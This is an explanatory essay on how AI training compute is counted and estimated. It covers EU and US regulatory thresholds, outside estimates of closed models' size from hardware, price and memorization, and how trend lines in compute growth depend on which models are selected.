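Synthetic data is text that another model generated for training. Generating it takes only forward passes, at 2N operations per token, but the generating model may be much larger than the model being trained, and developers often discard most of its output. According to the essay, generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. A developer who downloads the same kind of data from the internet would report no compute for generating it.

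In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes the student seem to have needed very little. But if a company distils ten students from one teacher and adds the teacher's compute to each, it counts that compute ten times.

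Developers also run many small experiments before the final training run and abandon some large runs partway. Erben's group leaves both out because they produce knowledge rather than parameters of the finished model. They still used chip time, so a compute figure that excludes them is a poor guide to what a company spent.

Recomputation saves memory by discarding some intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N operations per token, for a total of 8N instead of 6N. Google reported that PaLM's chips ran at 57.8 per cent of peak speed counting the repeated operations and 46.2 per cent not counting them, so including them raised the figure by a quarter.

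A developer could also give less weight to operations at lower numerical precision. Epoch AI's database makes no such adjustment, and Erben and colleagues support the same convention. They argue that with equal FLOP, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers, so an unadjusted count is the better guide to capability. They make an exception for BitNet, a design with one-bit parameters that replaces most multiplications with additions. They weight its operations by the energy each one takes, which gives 0.16 × N × D instead of 6 × N × D. The result is not comparable with an ordinary FLOP count.

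### One model, several totals

A hypothetical model shows how much these choices matter. It has 100 billion active parameters, and its developer pretrains it on 13 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion are synthetic. The developer kept these from 5 trillion tokens generated by a larger private model, which has 200 billion active parameters and was trained earlier on 15 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates another trillion tokens and trains on them. The developer repeats the forward pass throughout training to save memory, and has also spent 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on experiments and an abandoned run.

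| Work | Calculation | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Epoch AI's database | European Commission | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 100 billion × 13 trillion | 7.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | (2 + 6) × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion | 2.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Recomputation | 2 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 2.8 | no | no | yes |
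| Experiments and abandoned run | assumed | 3.0 | no | no | yes |
| Training the larger model | 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 18.0 | no | no | yes |
| Total (10²⁴ FLOP) | | | 8.6 | 10.6 | 34.4 |

Counting only pretraining gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the broadest count gives more than four times as much. Epoch AI adds pretraining and post-training without weighting them and leaves out synthetic data, so its total is below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the Commission's total is just above it.

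Such differences are tolerable in a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, as long as everyone counts in the same way. They are a serious problem when someone compares two models of similar size or checks a model against a legal limit.

### What European law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

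The Act refers only to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and one of its recitals gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2025) told providers that they should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public text. The Commission also excludes safety testing, experiments that only informed the staff, recomputation, and the training of teacher models and of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. It counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

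These rules differ from those Erben's group proposed to the Joint Research Centre. The group would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. It would exclude ordinary synthetic data because other models can reuse it, though it acknowledges that this conflicts with the recital. It would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. The two approaches differ most for combined models. If a developer builds a mixture of experts out of ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP under the Commission's wording. Erben's group recommends counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP.

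A second European threshold counts compute differently. The Commission takes training compute of 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video is "general-purpose", and it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates toward this threshold. One model can therefore have two legally correct figures for training compute. GPT-3, at 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, would exceed this threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

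The usual rule puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 per cent below the upper threshold of 10²⁵. Post-training would probably take the total past the threshold, but how much of it counts is debatable. The Commission excludes the training of teacher models, which may include the specialist models behind V4. The guidelines also accept any estimate that the provider believes is accurate within 30 per cent, so a developer near the threshold could in good faith report a figure on either side of it.

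The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission uses them for enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Neither the Act nor the guidelines require providers to disclose training compute publicly. Providers give their technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, and the Act protects trade secrets. The law may therefore make developers calculate their training compute more carefully without filling any of the gaps in Epoch AI's database.

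### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model, but does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Most of its duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with over 500 million dollars in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same compute threshold, which take effect at the start of 2027.

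*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared American and foreign AI rules up to June 2026. It found that the stricter state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A bipartisan draft of a federal bill from June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2026).

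These laws would not cover the hypothetical model above under any of the counts in the table. The choice of counting rule matters for models near 10²⁶, including any Claude models close to Anthropic's stated bound.

### Why a fixed threshold changes its meaning

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was half the estimated training compute of GPT-4 when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. By late 2026, it was about 1/94 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The threshold, which at first covered only a few of the largest models, now also covers models trained with far less compute than the largest ones.

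Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed such limits by projecting the growth of total training compute and how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ (both ranges are 90 per cent intervals). In their forecast, the number of new models above each limit also rises each year, so a regulator's workload would grow at an increasing rate.

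They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast under this threshold is only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This fits the aim that Erben and colleagues suggest for compute thresholds, which is to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ or tie it to the frontier, with reviews twice a year. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a moving threshold would now be 9.4 × 10²⁵, almost the same as the American states' fixed threshold.

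Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that any regulator with a fixed threshold will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. It adds that its projections probably undercount models well below the frontier, because fewer of them are notable or publicly documented.

A moving threshold tied to the largest training run has its own drawbacks. Setting it requires knowing the size of that run, which the developer may keep secret. One unusually large run could also suddenly exempt many other models from oversight, although they would be no less dangerous than before. And better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold meant to catch models capable of serious harm. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on whether it is meant to follow the frontier or to find every model above a given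 level of danger.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best-known defence comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when no tests of the finished model are possible. Outsiders can check it without seeing a company's data or designs. It also rises with spending, so a high threshold leaves small companies alone. Heim and Koessler admit that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models with high compute are harmless and some with low compute may be dangerous. They therefore treat it as a first filter, which selects models for closer examination. (Lennart Heim is also an author of the study for the Joint Research Centre, so the two are not independent.)

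Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to base rules on a compute threshold. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B of 2024 despite having more than twenty times the parameters and using about five times the training compute. This is a strong argument against comparing raw compute across years, but a weaker one against using compute to identify current frontier models, because both models were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and neither was among the most capable of its day.

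Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind contributors make three more specific arguments in their essay. First, some compute raises capability much more than other compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though this is a guess, and part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. Second, the usual total leaves out compute used for teacher models, reward models and often synthetic data. Third, tools such as web search make a model more capable after training. Raising or lowering the limit would solve none of these problems.

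The Commission's guidelines partly answer the second objection because they count private synthetic data, but they explicitly exclude teacher models and reward models. The other two objections matter less if a threshold is only used to decide which models to examine. The essay accepts this, and predicts that the most advanced capabilities will keep appearing in the models that use the most compute.

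Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models casts doubt on that expectation. According to the statement, some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, at a time when the largest training runs were probably several times bigger. If so, the compute threshold in the American state laws excludes some of the models it was meant to cover.

Anthropic had already changed its position in June. It had supported 10²⁶ as a starting threshold in California, but its policy framework, aimed mainly at the US federal government, proposed 10²⁵ (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It allows for a later switch to a threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. McCandlish said the lower threshold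 would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. In October 2026 he wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later added that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and that compliance costs would give well-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

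The factor of a hundred is about right for GPT-6 Astra, but not for the Claude models that Anthropic describes. The June framework would also exempt most startups, because few of them earn or spend that much. Sacks has a stronger point about the long run. If Kumar and Manning are right, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP will be routine by 2028, and the revenue and spending test will then almost entirely determine which companies the law covers.

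## Estimates of undisclosed models made from outside

The training compute figures above for GPT-4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are outside estimates. Outsiders can often find out roughly how many chips a company has, how fast its model generates output, what it charges for that output, and how much the model has memorized. The number of chips helps them estimate training compute, the price mostly helps with active parameters, and the amount memorized helps with total parameters.

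### Chips and running time

Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second at a given numerical precision. Utilization, the share of that speed a training run achieves, is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, to test this method against the usual rule. Training took about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, whose peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, at roughly 40 per cent utilization. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the hardware route gives

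31 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware figure is 16 per cent higher than the rule's figure. Some of the chip-hours probably went to restarts after failures and to post-training, which the rule leaves out. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing models across years.

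DeepSeek-V3 is a harder case. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million GPU hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. Assuming 40 per cent utilization at 16-bit precision gives 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 per cent above the 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculated from parameters and tokens. But DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's peak speed. Assuming 40 per cent of that higher peak gives 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is 2.4 times too high, because the run achieved only 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Lower precision does not reliably speed up training as much as it raises the peak speed, so an outsider needs to know both the precision and the utilization achieved at that precision.

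For closed models, the number of chips and the running time are also uncertain. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, started from rumours that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Assuming three months at 40 per cent utilization, he estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, but both are probably based on the same leaks.

He had less evidence about the largest models of 2026. He guessed that a leading company had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and used 300 megawatts of it for pretraining, enough to power about 200,000 H100s. Running those chips for three months at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. There is no public information on what share of its chips a company devotes to one training run, or for how long.

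If the chip count, training duration and utilization could each be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the combined error is typically about a factor of two. If all three are too high or too low by that much, the estimate is off by a factor of 3.4. Assuming the wrong numerical precision could double the error again.

### Serving speed and price

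A language model produces its output one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Companies process many users' requests together in a batch, so that the chips can read the parameters once for all of them. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the reading time depends on the total parameters, not just the active ones. In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips read nearly all the parameters.

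A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1.1 terabytes of memory and needs about 30 milliseconds to read all of it. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 0.9 terabytes. Reading it once for each token takes about 25 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 40 tokens per second. For a model with 200 billion parameters, the limit would be about 370 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower because the chips also read stored data about each user's text and exchange results. But a model that runs much faster than another on the same hardware is probably smaller.

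Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this reasoning to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. He started with GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion parameters, and compared what OpenAI offered customers in late 2024:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
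| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |

Erdil then calculated how cheaply H200 chips, at an assumed three dollars an hour each, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it at various speeds. He found that a model had to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters, to be served comfortably at over 100 tokens per second, at GPT-4o's price and with some profit. He wrote that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

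Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. Anthropic served the model at around 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, and Erdil calculated that a very well-tuned system might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. His conclusion that Sonnet was much smaller than GPT-4 therefore depended on his assumption that Anthropic charged a large markup. Sonnet also slowed little on long texts, which was consistent with a smaller model.

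Both estimates depend on GPT-4's size, which OpenAI has never confirmed. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is wrong, the estimate for GPT-4o is wrong by the same proportion. Erdil's scaled-down versions also keep GPT-4's ratio of total to active parameters. A model with fewer active parameters for its total would cost less to run, so the same price could be consistent with a larger total.

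Speed and price can also change while the model stays the same. A company can raise the speed by putting fewer users in each batch, at a higher cost per token, or by storing the parameters in fewer bits. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a faster method predicts several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. Nesov assumes this triples the speed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of estimates from serving costs at a factor of two or more, so Erdil's stated margin is at the optimistic end.

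### Memory limits of serving hardware

Nesov also calculated the largest model that a given generation of hardware could serve at an acceptable speed. The basic unit is a rack, a cabinet of chips connected closely enough to work as one machine. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists 13.4 terabytes of memory for Nvidia's GB200 rack, 20.7 terabytes for the newer GB300, and a read speed of 576 terabytes per second for both. At that speed, reading the full memory takes 23 milliseconds on the GB200 and 36 on the GB300.

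Nesov set a minimum speed of 80 tokens per second. With speculative decoding yielding three tokens per pass, each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. He assumed that half the memory holds parameters and half holds users' stored text. A model too large for one rack can be split across several, each holding some of the layers, but every token then has to pass through all the racks in turn. A pass through two GB200 racks takes about 35 milliseconds, and a third rack would exceed the limit. At four bits per parameter, two racks hold a model of about 27 trillion parameters. The newer GB300 rack has more memory but reads it at the same speed, so a single rack takes nearly all the allowed time and the limit is lower, at about 20 trillion parameters.

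These are upper limits, and a company may well build something smaller. To estimate what companies actually build, Nesov combined the limits with his estimates of training compute and an assumption about tokens per parameter. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 suggested an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter for a large dense model. Nesov tripled this for a mixture of experts with eight times as many total as active parameters, which gives 120. Setting D = 120 × N in the usual rule gives

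N = √(C / 720).

For 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the estimate is 1.3 trillion active parameters, or about 10 trillion in total. He used this as his guess for Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's largest models. He made his projections for later years by applying the same approach to expected hardware.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Limit from serving hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
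| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | at least 1,700 trillion |

Total parameters rise so steeply partly because Nesov expects models from 2028 to have 30 total parameters for each active one, instead of eight. He also expects a shortage of text. The 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, but he assumes that only 200 trillion tokens of unique text exist. He therefore assumes that the text is repeated about twice and that the model is about twice as large as it would otherwise be. By 2031, the shortage would be fifteenfold, and he allows for nearly four repetitions and a model four times as large.

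The projected sizes are very sensitive to these assumptions. If training compute in 2028 were a quarter of what Nesov projected and everything else stayed the same, the total would be about 85 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion.

Nesov's 2026 ratio of eight total parameters to one active is also disputed. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), another LessWrong post, asked why closed models should still have roughly GPT-4's ratio when open ones such as Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have about 30 to one. With that ratio, and the 240 tokens per active parameter that Nesov pairs with it, his 2026 compute would imply about 0.95 trillion active and 29 trillion total parameters. That total is nearly three times his and slightly above what the hardware could serve. The memory limit therefore makes this combination of assumptions unlikely, but it cannot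 settle which of the others is right.

Epoch AI used Kimi K2.6 as its example model when it calculated how many tokens the world's chips could produce, and warned that little is known about how closed frontier models differ from it. It added that the results depend on the model, the numerical format and the speculative decoding settings.

### Memorized facts and texts

Researchers have recently tried to measure a model's size from the facts it can recall. Most abilities can improve without more parameters, but a model has to store any fact it cannot work out from other facts. Earlier experiments put the storage capacity of language models at about two to four bits per parameter. According to Li, the founding year of an institution takes about nine bits even when the model can infer the era, so storing one such year would take two to five parameters.

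Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many of the harder ones require the date an institution was founded, or a computer scientist's field and one real piece of that person's work. He tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line relating the share of correct answers to the logarithm of the parameter count. The line explained 91 per cent of the variation.

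To estimate the error for an unknown model, Li refitted the line without some of the models and then predicted their sizes. The median error was a factor of 1.48. His predictions were within a factor of two of the true size for 72 per cent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 per cent. The 90 per cent interval extends about threefold in each direction, so for an estimate of one trillion parameters it runs from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Li acknowledges that this is wider than the uncertainty in estimates from serving costs. But his method does not depend on guesses about hardware or profit margins, so it can serve as a check on Erdil's.

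Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in the number of correct answers, compared with 41 per cent for active parameters.

His error rates may be too low for closed models. He removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, which makes scores rise more smoothly with size. He also had to exclude Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from the estimates because he had used it to select questions. Some models refuse to answer questions they could get right, which can lower their scores by tens of percentage points. He therefore treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds. Several closed models also appear to be larger than any open one, so he had to extend the fitted line beyond the data to estimate their sizes.

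Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested models' memory of texts instead of facts. He gave them fragments of widely copied works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and recorded how often they predicted the next word correctly. He repeated this for many texts and fragment lengths, reduced each model's results to one score, and fitted a curve relating score to size for 19 dense open-weight models. The curve explained 95 per cent of the variation in size. A separate test of which of two models is larger had precision and recall of around 90 per cent.

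Nikolić claims only to give lower bounds on model size. He tested his method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and every bound was at or below the true size. He then applied it to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. A correct lower bound can still be far too low, so the test on open models does not establish how close his figures for the closed models are. His bounds reproduced the order of sizes within companies' product lines. They also rose strongly from one generation to the next for some developers, while others seemed to keep their models below a fixed size.

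The method assumes that popular texts are about equally common in every developer's training data and that size affects the score more than anything else does. Nikolić notes that if models differed greatly in training length but little in size, the score would measure training length. This is a concern for comparisons across years because Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than seven times as many tokens as Llama 2 70B.

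*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a third study, found larger differences between developers. Recall of facts again rose with the logarithm of size, but size explained only 79 per cent of the variation across 16 dense models and 71 per cent across 28 models of both kinds. Llama models consistently recalled more facts than expected for their size, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models recalled fewer. Nobody can measure this difference for a developer that has never published a model's size. Comparing two models from the same company avoids much of this problem, so recall is better evidence of whether a new Claude model is larger than an old one than of how large either is.

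Ordinary benchmark scores are a much worse guide to size. According to Li, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on tests of reasoning. On his own questions, release date made no measurable difference among 100 models once he allowed for size. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to compute, because post-training can raise them with little additional computation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's index of capabilities, with nearly the same pretraining loss. Anyone judging by the scores would have assumed a much larger pretraining run.

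### Anthropic's corrections

Developers rarely say whether an outside estimate is right. Anthropic has done so twice, and both times the estimates were too high.

In early 2025, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick published an article that described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic contacted him, he added a correction, which Willison (2025) quoted. It said that the model was not in the 10²⁶ class and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, though Anthropic said future models would be much bigger. At $3 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 10 million chip-hours. With the chips and utilization of the Llama run, that comes to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a seventh of the original figure.

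The second correction covered many more models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

Nesov had estimated the pretraining compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The day after the statement, he described in a reply to backslashN which of his assumptions he would now change. The table gives both versions, with training token counts calculated from his figures.

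| Assumption about the Opus 4 series | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Numerical precision in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Pretraining compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Utilization when serving users | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |

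The compute estimate fell by a factor of four, with a factor of two from dropping the assumption of 8-bit training and another from revising the number of chips. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training because Nvidia designed its next generation of chips to be especially fast at that precision. This was a reasonable inference about the industry but not evidence about Anthropic.

Nesov's estimate of active parameters changed much less, falling by a factor of 1.4, while his estimate of training tokens fell by a factor of 2.9. He had some evidence about active parameters from the price of Opus, since they largely determine what a model costs to run. He had no comparable evidence about the tokens and derived them from an assumed optimum, so any error in that optimum carried over to the compute estimate. An outsider could therefore estimate a model's active parameters fairly well and still be far off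 on its training compute.

Prices were also weak evidence of model size. Nesov's original guess seemed to fit reports about Anthropic's profit margins, but the cost per token depends on active parameters divided by utilization. A model with 650 billion active parameters at 65 per cent utilization costs nearly as much to run as one with 450 billion at 40 per cent, so Nesov could not tell from the margins which size was right.

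Nesov chose the new values to fit Anthropic's statement, but other combinations would fit equally well, such as 650 billion active parameters and 19 trillion tokens, which also give about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He thinks that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are exceptions that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He still lowered his forecast for the next, larger generation, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2027 frontier model to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the one Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027. His projections for 2028 and 2031 start from the same assumption about precision, and he has not published new ones.

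Collecting more estimates would not have corrected these errors. Averaging helps when some estimates are too high and others too low for unrelated reasons. If ten analysts all assume 8-bit training and the company used 16-bit, their estimates will all tend to be about double the true value, and so will the average. Many estimates of closed models also depend on the same leak about GPT-4, or on the assumption that companies train close to a compute-optimal ratio. Comparing methods that make different assumptions is a better check, such as estimating total parameters from recall and active parameters from price, but neither of these constrains the number of training tokens.

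Such errors also affect growth rates, because outside estimates have largely replaced developers' own figures since 2020. If the 2026 estimates were all four times too high, an estimated fivefold annual growth rate since 2020 would really have been about fourfold.

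## Databases and trend lines: how fast size and compute have grown

A published growth rate, such as fivefold a year, is the slope of a line through the estimates for many models. To draw the line, an analyst chooses a set of models, finds or estimates the training compute of each, and plots its logarithm against the release date. The line has the equation

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The analyst picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude a year, and 10^b is the annual growth factor. A slope of 0.7, for example, means fivefold growth.

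### One set of models, several slopes

Eleven models are enough to show how much the results depend on which models are included. The figures for GPT-4, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini Ultra are outside estimates, and the Gemini Ultra estimate comes from Epoch AI. The ranks compare each model only with earlier ones in the table.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Rank at release |
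|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 3 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
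| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Fitting a line to three selections from this table, with two start dates, gives these growth factors:

| Selection | From May 2020 | From March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 2.7 a year | 2.5 a year |
| Top three at release | 4.1 a year | 4.9 a year |
| Record-holders only | 4.1 a year | 3.2 a year |

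The line through all eleven models is the flattest because DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3 32B lower its later end. It describes well-known models in general, while the other two lines describe the frontier.

The later start date lowers the growth rate of the record-holders but raises that of the top three. The difference is due to Llama 2 70B, which ranks third in July 2023 with a small fraction of GPT-4's compute and so lowers the start of the shorter line. Without it, the top-three growth factor from March 2023 would be 3.3 instead of 4.9. Real trends use more models, so a single one matters less, but the same effects appear in published figures.

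### Epoch AI's database

Most recent trend estimates draw on Epoch AI's database, which covers over 3,700 models from the 1950s onwards, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. When a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's parameters and training data. If it can't, it estimates compute from hardware and running time, or from cost. When those are also missing, it may infer compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

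Each entry has an uncertainty label. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31 (all three are 90 per cent intervals). The true value behind a Speculative entry of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI's long-run trends use only models it flags as notable. According to its June 2026 documentation, a model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results or comparable historical significance. The citation threshold has risen since the 2024 trend study, which used 1,000.

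A model can also qualify if its training cost exceeds one million dollars or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. This rule selects models partly by the quantity whose growth the trend is meant to measure. As the highest training cost rises, so does the minimum, and cheaper models can qualify only under another criterion. This selection effect should be weaker for trends in frontier models, which are large by definition.

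Coverage is uneven too. In June 2026 the database had only 215 models from before 2010. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent new models within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so a trend through all notable models may look too steep at its recent end until Epoch AI adds the smaller models.

### From a 3.4-month doubling to fivefold a year

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published the first widely cited trend in 2018. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. It had increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics cards, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. The trend rested on 15 systems, chosen because they were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail for an estimate.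 Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

The trend ended almost immediately. If it had continued, the largest model of May 2020 would have used over 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The researcher Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much, and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

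Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, tried to reconcile these results with a larger dataset of 123 systems. They divided the history into three eras:

| Era | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72, without the largest | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |

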